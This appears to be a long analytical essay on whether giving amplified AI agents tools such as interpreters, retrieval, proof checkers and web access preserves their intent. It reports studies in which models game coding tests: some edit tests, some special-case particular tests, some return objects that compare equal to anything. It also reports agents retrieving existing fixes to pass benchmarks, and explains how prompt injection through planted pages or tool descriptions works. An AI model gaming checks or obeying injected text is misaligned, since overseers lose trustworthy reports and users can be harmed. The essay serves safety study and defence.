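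The root model of an RLM has the same problem. If three calls out of a thousand return a refusal instead of a label, the code may leave them out of the count. The root model will not detect this unless it has written a check or printed the right part of the list. Like the leader in universal amplification, it can also return a variable it has never read.

A system can preserve this information by saving every call and variable, and code describes a procedure more exactly than a model's account of its own reasoning does. But reading it all is hard. A list of 1,000 users contains 499,500 pairs, and if a program asked a model about each pair, a reviewer could check only a sample. The code can also be long. HyperTool blocks that combined results from many calls averaged 45 lines, and 75 in repository tasks.

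Du and colleagues criticise systems that hand work to sub-agents for hiding details, which makes it harder to step in or recover from mistakes. Their own blocks raise a similar problem, though the code remains visible. Their rule is that a result should return to the main trace if it might change the plan or needs judgement, but the model decides which results qualify. In their tests a block could run for up to ten hours, compared with two minutes for an ordinary tool call, so much can happen between two entries in the trace.

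### Compared with universal amplification

| | Universal amplification | Recursive language models | HyperTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the input | External memory; the leader gets a pointer | A variable; the root model gets a short description | The model's own context window |
| Who answers subquestions | Copies of the same agent | Other models, often smaller ones | No one; the code calls only tools |
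| What programs do | Work on the memory | Work on the input and call models | Call tools and process the results |
| What agents share | One memory | Only the text that the code passes on | Nothing, as there is one agent |
| Final output | Can be whatever a program returns | Can be a stored variable | The model writes it |
| Purpose | A stronger agent with the same intent | Better answers on long inputs | Better tool use with a shorter trace |

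The RLM is a much closer match. Its Python session is working memory, since the system starts a new session for each input. But a model called from that session cannot follow pointers into it, so the code has to copy out the text that model needs. At a recursion depth of 2 or more, the copy can go into a variable in the called model's own session, where that model can explore it piece by piece.

The biggest technical difference is that agents start the calls in universal amplification, while programs start them in an RLM, so the tree of calls continues inside the code. A depth limit stops the tree from growing deeper forever but does not restrict the number of calls at each level. A budget like meta-execution's would restrict that number. For Qwen3-Coder, the only restraint on the number of calls was a sentence asking the model to make fewer.

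The RLM also lacks parts of amplification that matter for safety. No person helps decide how to split a question or judges the answers. The models that answer subquestions need not be copies of the root model, so trust in the root model does not automatically extend to them. The training was a single round of learning from a larger model, with no step that uses the improved model to help build its successor.

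The developers of all these systems wanted better performance, and none of them tested whether intent is preserved. Higher scores do not show that it is, because a benchmark that compares a list of pairs with the correct list gives full marks however the system produced its list. A low score does not show that intent was lost, since the cause may be only a syntax error. Zhang and colleagues describe guardrails for RLMs as highly underexplored. A test of intent would have to look for cases where the interpreter or the extra calls led a system to pursue something its overseer did not want, including cases where it still got the right answer.

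## Whether adding a tool leaves the agent's intent unchanged

Amplification is supposed to preserve intent by induction. H wants the right thing and A is trying to help, so H working with copies of A should still be trying to do the right thing. So should the model that learns from them in the next round. Adding a tool doesn't seem to change this, because a tool has no aims of its own.

In that simple form, the argument is invalid, because a whole can lack a property that all its parts have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised this objection with Christiano. Suppose good people carry out the steps of a Turing machine by hand, and none of them knows what it is computing. Their goodness doesn't make the computation good. Even if they are allowed to depart from the rules, they can't prevent a harm they don't understand. A tool can put one person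 in the same position, since someone can have good reasons for running a program they don't understand but no influence over what it does.

Christiano replied that he had never argued that aligned parts make an aligned whole. In his view, systems become misaligned because something in them optimises for the wrong thing. He wants to start with weak agents that contain no such optimisation, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. This is a much better argument, and it gives a test for tools. A tool passes if neither it nor the way agents use it introduces a search for outcomes the overseer would reject. A calculator passes because it returns the same product whatever the user plans to do with it.

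The argument also relies on each round adding only a little capability. Christiano wants alignment to hold from one round to the next, so that the most capable trusted system is never far behind the one in training. More copies of A usually make a modest difference, but a search engine can give an agent access to most published knowledge in one round.

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* rejects "preserve alignment" as an invalid concept, noting that informal accounts expect each new agent to take on more important or more general tasks than the last. I think this complaint is fair. An agent that behaved well on small questions has not shown how it behaves on large ones, so there may be nothing definite to preserve.

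### Tools without aims

The idea that an AI could be useful without having aims is older than amplification. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed it in a critique of Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the user can ignore.

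Karnofsky described two programs, a tool and an agent, that both calculate which action would maximise some quantity P, given the available data. The tool then explains the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all software, and that even a very advanced AI could run in "tool mode".

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that agents would outcompete tool AIs. One reason is that waiting for people slows tool AIs down. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed. Gwern's other reason is that acting helps a system think. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute, and when to consult a database or an external memory. It can also choose to only answer questions,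 so it should do at least as well as a tool once it has enough experience to learn when acting is unhelpful.

That last step is about performance and doesn't show that the extra actions are safe. Gwern also doubts that tool mode is safe. A summary of a plan may leave out the drawback people would care about most, and people check a system's answers less as they come to trust it.

Karnofsky and Gwern were discussing whole AI systems, whereas a tool in an amplification scheme is a part that an agent calls, so Karnofsky's defence is less useful here. If A asks for a route and then drives it, A carries out the action, and the combination is an agent even though the map software still has no aims. A powerful enough calculation of P can also cause trouble before anyone acts on it.

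### Search inside the amplification step

Christiano's *Aligning a toy model of optimization* considers an extreme case, a magic box that takes a program for scoring n-bit strings and returns the string with the highest score. Trying every string would take 2ⁿ evaluations, but the box uses only about as much computation as n evaluations. For 40-bit strings, that is about 40 evaluations instead of a trillion.

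The box has no aims either. But two calls to it are enough to build a dangerous AI:

1. The first call finds a program that accurately predicts the data from a set of sensors, including one that reports a reward.
2. The second finds a policy that earns a high reward when it interacts with those predictions.

A tool without aims can return an agent that has them. If the agent's policy runs for a long time and the reward is hard to tamper with, the policy may gain influence over the world to earn more reward.

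In the comments, Christiano suggested using the box to check its own output. If people can write a test for bad behaviour on a given input, the box can search for an input on which a program fails, and people can refuse to run the program if it finds one. One reader pointed out that the box can't search directly for a program that never fails, because scoring each candidate would require another call to the box. People would have to fall back on rejecting programs that fail, which at worst leaves a system that does nothing. Another reader doubted that anyone could write the test, since a deceptive program might behave differently on inputs that people could test.

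Ordinary amplification faces a similar problem. In a discussion of whether amplification could reproduce creative insight, Christiano said that one could put an exponential search inside the amplification step. Amplification would then have the same structure as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour earns reward. He wrote that this was easy "if you don't care about alignment", and that the hard part was doing it without introducing malign optimisation.

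The search need not be impractically slow. Suppose the task is to find a string of bits that passes some test. The first round searches all 1,024 strings of ten bits, and the distilled model learns which beginnings are unlikely to lead to a string that passes. The next round uses that model to decide where to look first, so it can search longer strings without trying them all. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, improved in this way. One participant objected that a model may learn a trick it can't explain to the agents that use it, and then the trick won't help them with longer strings. Using the model only to estimate how promising each beginning is avoids some of this difficulty.

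The danger comes from how the search scores answers. If it scores them by people's approval, it can favour answers that mislead people, just as a system trained on users' ratings can. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that even well-meaning agents can carry out harmful optimisation of this kind.

Even a perfect test may check too little of what a program does. In Yudkowsky's example, someone asks for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to check that the program solves the cube, but much harder to check that it doesn't also use the computer's memory to transmit phone signals. Christiano proposed a more capable overseer who could see why the agent had chosen a particular program. Giving an overseer that insight is a separate research problem, and it is harder when the agent uses a tool whose workings nobody can inspect.

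A tool should be judged by how many possibilities it searches, what it scores them on, and how much the score leaves out, rather than by whether it has aims. A program that searches for the prime factors of a number can safely be made as powerful as one likes, because only one set of factors is correct, but a program that searches for the most convincing business plan can go wrong in far more ways.

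### Inputs that make the agent fail

A tool can also cause trouble through what it returns. An agent may behave well on everything its developers tried but badly on some text that a search engine finds. In October 2016, Christiano proposed addressing this with security amplification, which uses the agent to build another agent for which such inputs are much harder to find.

Making an agent A more secure is different from making it more reliable. If A fails at random 1% of the time, a majority vote of three independent copies fails only about 0.03% of the time. But if a particular sentence always makes A fail, all three copies fail on it. Christiano therefore measures security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the agent fail. If each round of amplification multiplied that difficulty, later agents could become very hard to attack even if the first one was not.

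He hoped to achieve this with meta-execution, in which no agent sees the whole input. Suppose A fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". One agent would see only "the sentence with list of words [x]", and other agents would each look at one word and answer questions about it. Together they could work out what the sentence means without any of them reading the phrase. An attacker would then have to get the agents to write the phrase themselves, which the agents could make unlikely by varying their wording at random.

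An agent using a search engine this way would ask small questions about a page, such as whether [page] gives a figure for rainfall, instead of reading it. Ordinary retrieval systems paste whole passages into the model's input.

Splitting up the text doesn't obviously protect against a bad argument, because someone eventually has to judge whether the argument is sound. Agents could judge it one step at a time and then review a description of how they did so, but an argument might be convincing at every level of review. The difficulty of finding such an argument would limit security, however many rounds of review were added. Christiano wasn't sure, though, that an argument that survived every review should count as an attack.

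The method would also remove only weaknesses inherited from people, not those that training can introduce. Christiano later added a note saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that meta-execution alone could not work. Nobody has shown that security amplification works for the kind of text a search engine returns.

Christiano also left much of this outside his scheme. He wrote that a useful but potentially malign source of data is a problem whether a system learns from it or merely consults it, and that the solution depends on the source. Cotra's condition that unlearned components must preserve alignment was meant to rule out such a source. Christiano's induction doesn't show that an agent with an open search engine will be safe, because it assumes that someone has dealt with the search engine separately.

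### A larger policy

Even if the tool runs no dangerous search and returns only harmless text, the agent still has to decide when to call it and what to do with the results, and nobody has yet seen it make those decisions.

If O is the set of observations an agent can receive and U is the set of actions it can take, its policy is

π: O → U

A tool adds a set of possible calls, C, and a set of possible results, R. The agent now needs a policy

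π⁺: O ∪ R → U ∪ C

Tests of π do not cover the observations or actions that the tool adds. They may not even show what π⁺ does with an old observation, since the agent can now respond to a familiar question with a tool call. Persistent memory also enlarges O, because the agent can read records from earlier episodes.

In *capability amplification*, Christiano counts one policy as at least as good as another if people would be at least as happy with it in any situation that "might arise in practice". Adding a tool changes which situations might arise. For example, an agent that can only write text may produce a command to delete a folder without any effect, but the same text deletes the folder once the agent has access to a command line.

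Giving an agent with 10 actions five more raises the number of possible five-step sequences from 10⁵ = 100,000 to 15⁵ = 759,375. About 87% of the 759,375 sequences include at least one new action, so no test of the original agent could have covered them.

This count is only an illustration. Many of the sequences are pointless or have the same effect, and a trained model generalises, so developers needn't test each one. On the other hand, treating a tool as one action leaves out most of what it can do, because a single call to an interpreter can contain any program. The sequences also differ in importance, since five new ways to add numbers may matter less than one way to send money.

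### The same model with and without retrieval

Experiments can test the assumption that harmless tools leave a model's behaviour unchanged. The simplest design compares the answers of one model, with its weights unchanged, with and without retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the question. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) did this in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, using eleven models and 5,592 harmful questions that the models ought to refuse.

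The search program drew on 20 million paragraphs of English Wikipedia and supplied the five best matches for each question. Another model judged whether the answers were unsafe. With these documents, the share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently with documents, mostly for the worse.

Harmful documents explain little of this. Only 5.3% of the sets of paragraphs contained a harmful answer to the question, and the rate of unsafe answers rose even when the documents were safe:

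| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

In one case, a model read about police using GPS trackers to follow vehicles and turned this into advice on evading pursuit. Models also added dangerous details from their own knowledge, although they were told to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful questions but doesn't prepare it to refuse when its task is to summarise sources.

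Gemma's apparent improvement is misleading because it was poor at using documents and refused 22% of harmless questions in a separate test. Zephyr had little safety training to begin with. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed close to its original rate when given safe documents, so the effect is not inevitable.

One weakness of the comparison is that the instructions changed along with the documents. Telling a model to answer from the passages provided pushes it towards answering, which may explain some of the increase. The models also didn't choose to search, so the experiment tests how they respond to new observations but not which new actions they choose.

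*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and four small open models on two benchmarks for bias and two for harm, first without retrieval, then as agents that could decide whether to search Wikipedia or the web. Retrieval made the models more useful. For example, Llama 3.2's score on questions about Wikipedia rose from 2.15 to 2.95 on a five-point scale.

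Agents had lower refusal rates than the models they were built on in all 60 comparisons, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. The reported rates average 87% without retrieval, 66% with Wikipedia and about 64% with the web. Most of the drop came from adding Wikipedia, although Yu and colleagues describe a steady decline as access widens. With the same agent software, moving from Wikipedia to the web lowered the refusal rate in only 12 of 20 cases.

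They also compared the agents with "uncensored" versions of the open models, altered to remove their tendency to refuse. On one bias benchmark, the uncensored Llama refused 74% of requests, while the ordinary Llama refused 45% to 50% once it could search. The Qwen agents, by contrast, refused far more often than the uncensored Qwen.

Yu and colleagues then told the agents to consider safety before searching and to check their answers afterwards. They conclude that such prompts fail to prevent the decline, but the average refusal rate did recover to between 72% and 77%, reversing roughly half of the drop.

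A later comparison in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) separates the content of web pages from the way an agent receives them. It uses 320 harmful behaviours and 1,405 web addresses, grouped by the position each page takes. Even pages with safety warnings and counterarguments increased harmful compliance by an average of 25% compared with no retrieval. Admitting only responsible sources would therefore not solve the problem.

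None of this proves that retrieval changed what the models were trying to do. Their weights were the same throughout. A model may have had a habit of refusing only questions asked in a familiar form, or it may have failed to notice that a summary would be harmful. Refusal rates can't show whether a model's aim changed or its judgement failed. Most of the models were also small or are now several generations old.

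The results are still a problem for the induction, which requires A to behave well as part of A⁺, while developers often have evidence only about A alone. Combining a well-behaved model with a mostly harmless encyclopedia was enough to produce unsafe answers. The combination needs its own tests, with the same instructions and tool the agent will have when deployed.

### Good intentions and harmful mistakes

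An agent can keep its intent and still do damage. For example, an agent trying to delete duplicate customer records might write a database command that also deletes the originals. Christiano would still call this agent aligned. He has said that his scheme aims to prevent catastrophes an AI intends, and that avoiding catastrophic mistakes is a different problem. To prevent such mistakes, developers can make the agent more competent or keep it out of situations where a mistake would be catastrophic.

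A calculator makes an agent more competent at little risk, whereas a command that can delete database records also makes its mistakes more harmful. Without that command, the agent could only have recommended deleting the wrong records, and someone might have noticed the mistake.

Tools also improve some abilities more than others. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and frequent critic of Christiano's scheme, worried that amplification might make a system much better at some tasks than at others, and that the resulting mix could be dangerous. For example, a code interpreter lets an agent process a million records in seconds but doesn't help it recognise when to stop and ask.

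## Tools whose results can be checked

A tool is checkable if it changes nothing outside the computation and people or agents can easily verify its results. For example, a factoring program may search billions of possibilities by a method nobody understands, but anyone can multiply the factors it returns and see whether they give the original number.

A tool of this kind is trustworthy as part of an amplification step under three conditions:

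- It has a fixed specification. What counts as a correct result is settled in advance, and the agent can't change it.
- Verifying a result takes less work than finding it, or at least someone can run the tool again and compare.
- It has no effects outside the computation, so a wrong result does no harm until an agent or a person acts on it.

Easy verification is valuable because amplification starts from weak agents. H can use a result from a system far more capable than A, or from one H doesn't trust at all, as long as A can check the result. But the check covers only what is in the specification, which was the problem with Yudkowsky's Rubik's Cube program.

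### Finding and checking

Suppose an agent has to find the prime factors of 8,633. If it tries the primes in order, it needs 24 divisions to reach 89 and find that 8,633 = 89 × 97. Checking the answer takes one multiplication. If both factors have ten digits, the same method needs at least 50 million divisions, while multiplying the factors by hand takes 100 products of single digits and some addition. Faster factoring methods exist, but they are still much slower than multiplying.

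Besides multiplying the factors, the check has to establish that both are prime, because an agent could return 1 and 8,633, which also give the right product.

Some answers take a lot of work to check. When a program searches ten million records for one that matches a description, a reviewer can confirm a reported match by looking at that record, but can confirm a report of no matches only by searching all the records again.

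### What each tool guarantees

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | An expression | A number | The number is the value of the expression | The expression fits the question |
| Sandboxed code | A program and its data | The program's output | This program gave this output on this data | The program does what the agent meant it to do |
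| Test suite | A program, with inputs and expected results | A pass or fail for each test | The program gave the expected results on those inputs | The expected results are right, or the program works on other inputs |
| Proof checker | A formal statement and a proof | Acceptance or an error | The statement follows from the axioms | The statement says what its author meant |

All of these guarantees assume that the tool itself works, which is a reason to repeat important checks on separately written software.

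A sandbox is an environment that cuts a program off from other files and machines. Rerunning the program takes as much computation as the first run, and the output may differ if it depends on the clock, random numbers or the software version. Code that can reach the network is no longer a checkable tool, even if it runs in the same interpreter.

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step of a proof. Its keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, so a serious check has to rule out that keyword and any added axioms. An overseer who trusts the checker has to read only the definitions and the statement, even if the proof is thousands of lines long. Lean's leaderboard for AI systems accepts any correct solution that passes its automatic comparison, readable or not.

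### What an interpreter adds

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, offer two proofs that tools enlarge the set of problems a language model can solve. One compares a model that only writes text with the same model plus a tool that computes a function H, which assigns a random string of m bits to every input. Without the tool, the model has to guess the string, and it succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If y is a solution that contains the string, then

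P<sub>text</sub>(y) = P<sub>tool</sub>(y) × 2⁻ᵐ

For m = 100, the tool user always finds a solution that would come up about once in 10³⁰ attempts without the tool. This is close to Christiano's example of an obstruction, in which a person's brain holds a random function, except that here the tool holds it. The result proves that a tool can supply something no amount of reasoning would produce. It is less relevant to a Python interpreter, which contains no such function. Lin and Xu treat H as an idealised version of real scrambling functions such as SHA-256, but a model could compute those step by step given enough room.

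Their other proof shows that for any limit on tokens, some problem is large enough that a text-only model runs out of space and one with an interpreter doesn't. For example, a loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens of code, but describing each check in words takes millions. This is much closer to why interpreters help in practice. The proof applies only to a single model with a limited context window, since a large enough tree of agents could divide up the ten million checks.

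The proofs also assume that a model loses nothing by having a tool, because it can always ignore the tool and write what the text-only model would have written. But a model trained to use code might become much less likely to produce those text-only solutions, even though they remain possible.

Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems, with Python available, and gave it 256 attempts at each of 512 hard competition problems. Of the 512, it solved about 79 (15.4%) that the text-only model could not, and failed on about 9 (1.8%) that the text-only model could solve. The model with Python was also about 9 points ahead on the problems least suited to computation. In one of these, it guessed from a simple case that the answer was √3, tested the guess numerically on other cases, and then looked for an algebraic proof.

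Some of the gain may come from the extra training, because the text-only model in this test appears to be the original Qwen3-8B, which did not have that training. Earlier studies cited by Lin and Xu make it less likely that the training explains the whole gain. They found that reinforcement learning without tools mostly makes a model better at problems it could already solve if given many attempts.

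Calling Python earlier and more often did not make the model more accurate. Lin and Xu first added a bonus to the reward for early calls, but this made training collapse. The algorithm scores each answer relative to others in its group, so when every answer in a group was correct, the reward for correctness cancelled out and only the bonus remained. About half of these correct answers were then penalized for calling Python later than average. A gentler method moved the first call from around 4,000 tokens to 1,000 and raised the average number of calls from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy stayed the same.

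### The statement, the proof and the paper

Proof checkers give the strongest guarantee of the four tools, but only for work that someone has formalised. In February 2026, OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at ten research problems and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". In October it released 722 manuscripts at once, by a model it had not made public. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have been formalised in Lean.

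A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but worries about the proofs that Lean has not verified.

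Even when Lean accepts a proof, someone has to check that the formal statement is the right one. Suppose a developer wants proof that a program sorts lists, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The statement also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

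A correct statement still leaves a gap between the formal proof and the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true theorem, that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. The false proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. They asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a proof that Lean accepted. Anyone who took this as confirmation of the original argument would have been wrong.

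They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result, a proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. In one lemma, the written paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, so it doesn't establish the paper's stronger claim. Another inequality and its proof also differ between the paper and the Lean code.

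Such mismatches are a natural result of how an AI translates a proof into Lean. The AI revises its translation until Lean accepts it, but no step checks the translation against the original. If the original proof is wrong, the AI can get a translation accepted only by changing the proof.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier-Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI has said that its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it does matter to a reader who wants to learn from the paper, or to an agent that takes a lemma from it and passes it to other agents as verified. Agents in an amplification tree should therefore pass on the formal statement,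 with any explanation marked as unchecked.

The paper also argues that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving ambiguities can be harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop). This result concerns the worst case. A person can still check one short statement, though doing so for hundreds of manuscripts takes a lot of skilled work.

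Formalising a proof is also much slower than running the checker. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports OpenAI's figures for Navier-Stokes. Finding the solution took about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took 17, about a fifth as long. In the factoring example, checking took a far smaller fraction of the time needed to find the answer.

### Tests that reject right answers and accept wrong ones

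Software rarely comes with a formal statement of what it should do, so developers rely on tests. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard benchmark for coding agents, has 500 problems from real Python projects. The agent receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix. One set of hidden tests fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and another set checks that the change hasn't broken anything else.

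OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that were not in the problem description. One set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, so any solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description didn't include. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

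Agents could pass such flawed tests through memory rather than skill if they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled a parameter that the hidden tests required and that the project's release notes mentioned.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Engineers identified 249 broken tasks, and a review by AI agents, with humans making the final judgment, identified 200. The most common problem the engineers found, in 9.4% of the tasks, was tests that checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full benchmark, gives a lower figure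 of 15% to 24%, but it counts only tasks that agents can't fairly solve.

The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Some of those passes may be legitimate, since a correct solution can pass a test that checks too little, but the score alone doesn't show which ones.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

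Agents also pass tests by looking up the answer. Hyrax (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, audited how Claude Opus 4.8 solved tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. In 63% of its successes, the model retrieved the existing fix from the project's history or the web. When Cursor blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model could evidently solve many of those tasks itself, but a retrieved fix passed the tests just as well.

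In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured a more direct kind of cheating. They took tasks from two coding benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the specification. In the "one-off" version, a test that expected 4 might expect 5 instead. In the "conflicting" version, the tests required both 4 and 5. They told models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop if they found a contradiction, so any pass meant the model had disobeyed.

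GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, which has shorter, self-contained problems. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or that counted a test's calls to a function and changed the result accordingly. Some wrote code that returned an object that compared as equal to anything.

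An agent that does this has been told what to do about a contradiction, so it has not simply misunderstood the task. Its behaviour helps it pass the test but works against the overseer's interests, and training on test results would reward it. A model may sometimes assume that the tests reflect what the user really wants, particularly in the one-off version, but that assumption is harder to believe when two tests contradict each other.

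Making the tests read-only is the most obvious remedy, since it restores the fixed specification. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but a model can still write code that treats particular tests as special cases. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but models then solved fewer of the original, legitimate tasks. One reason, OpenAI's audits suggest, is that an agent can't meet a requirement that appears only in a test it never sees.

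Instructions greatly affected how often some models cheated. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, the strictest wording reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time. Letting models flag a task for human intervention and end it lowered GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A person then has to decide whether the agent or the test is wrong.

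## Tools that reach the open world

Search engines, browsers, command lines and network connections link an agent to a world that its overseer doesn't control. Through them, the agent reads text written by strangers and takes actions that may be impossible to reverse. An email to the wrong person, unlike a wrong answer from a calculator, can do harm as soon as it arrives.

### A world that holds still and a world that changes

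Ought divided an amplification tree's interactions with the world into two kinds. In the first, the tree can treat the world as a fixed function, which always returns the same output for the same input. Looking something up on Google or Wikipedia is usually of this kind, as long as the information changes slowly compared with the time the tree needs to solve its problem. Any number of agents can then look up the same page, in any order, without affecting one another.

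In other cases, each exchange changes the situation. Suppose two agents in different branches write to the same customer, and one promises a refund while the other asks for proof of purchase. Each message is reasonable alone, but the customer receives both. The same problem arises when several agents share a computer that keeps its files between visits. Ought concluded that agents can't all have direct access to a world like this, and suggested two mechanisms.

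Some pointers to a customer work only once. An agent that holds the pointer &1 can send one message through it, and the reply arrives with a new pointer, &2. Nobody can copy these pointers, and an agent that hands one to another agent loses it. Only one agent at a time can therefore write to the customer, and no other message can have reached the customer since their last reply.

The other device keeps the conversation outside the tree. The system gives the tree a pointer to the transcript so far, and the tree works out the next message and stops. The system sends the message, adds the reply to the transcript, and runs the whole computation again. This takes a lot of computation, but the system can reuse any work that didn't depend on the new reply. The device also gives an overseer an obvious place to step in, since the tree proposes one outside action at a time.

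Both devices put actions in order, but neither checks whether those actions are good. They also work only if developers have correctly identified which tools change the world, which is hard because even a lookup can have outside effects. A search query reveals to whoever runs the server what the agent is working on. If the server keeps traces of requests where others can read them, a lookup can also carry a message.

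### How retrieval works and how it fails

Most retrieval systems follow the same steps:

1. A program splits a collection of documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. The agent writes a query, and the program converts it in the same way.
3. The program ranks the passages by how close they are to the query and returns the best few.
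4. The system adds those passages to the model's input, and the model answers from the combined text.

A common measure of closeness treats the two lists as vectors, q for the query and p for the passage, and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

A search program that ranks pages by their resemblance to a question doesn't check whether they are true. Suppose an agent asks for the maximum dose of a medicine, and the regulator halved the limit last year. An old page that uses almost the same words as the question may rank above the notice that changed the limit. The program would be working as specified, but the agent needs the current limit.

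Splitting the documents into passages causes other mistakes. The program may return a passage that gives a dose but miss the next one, which limits that dose to adults. A failed search is also hard to interpret, because the agent can't tell whether the information doesn't exist, isn't in the collection, or would have turned up with a different query.

Extra copies of the agent help less here than they do with arithmetic. If ten copies search the same collection with similar queries, they will probably get the same outdated page and agree on a wrong dose. Better evidence has to come from a separate source, but on the web two pages that look separate may both be copied from a third.

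### Planted documents and prompt injection

Those failures can happen without an attacker, but anyone who can publish a page can also write one for agents to find. The page may contain false information, or it may contain instructions, such as a line telling any AI system that reads it to forward the user's files. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the retrieved page as one stretch of text, and nothing in that text reliably distinguishes instructions the model should follow from content it should only read.

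Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and traced every attack on tool use among them to one cause, "principal trust inversion". In these attacks, the agent gives an outsider's text the trust it should reserve for its principals, the people it works for. The text can come from tool providers as well as web pages. A malicious provider can hide instructions in a tool's description, so an agent may be at risk before it calls the tool. Chu classified the papers without a second person to check the categories, but the common cause is plausible.

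Success rates depend heavily on the model, its tools and how many attempts the attacker makes. Chu cites a 98.2% success rate for an attack that inserts false records into an agent's memory, so the figure doesn't apply to attacks through web pages.

Even a low rate matters in a large tree. Suppose one page in a thousand contains a planted instruction and an agent obeys one such instruction in ten. A single page then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misleading an agent. If the tree reads 10,000 pages, the chance that at least one agent obeys an attacker is

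1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 63%

Amplification makes the tree more capable partly by letting it read more, and that also gives attackers more chances.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

When a model is told to ignore instructions in web pages, the same model still reads the pages and decides whether to follow them. A firmer approach uses one component to read and another to decide. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues developed one such design, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

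Suppose a user asks an agent to find the agenda in yesterday's meeting notes and email it to Priya. One model is given only this request and writes a program that opens the notes, extracts the agenda, looks up Priya's address and sends the email. A second model reads the notes and extracts the agenda, but it can't call any tools. If the notes contain an instruction to email the company's accounts to a stranger, the second model may try to follow it but can't send anything, and the instruction never reaches the first model.

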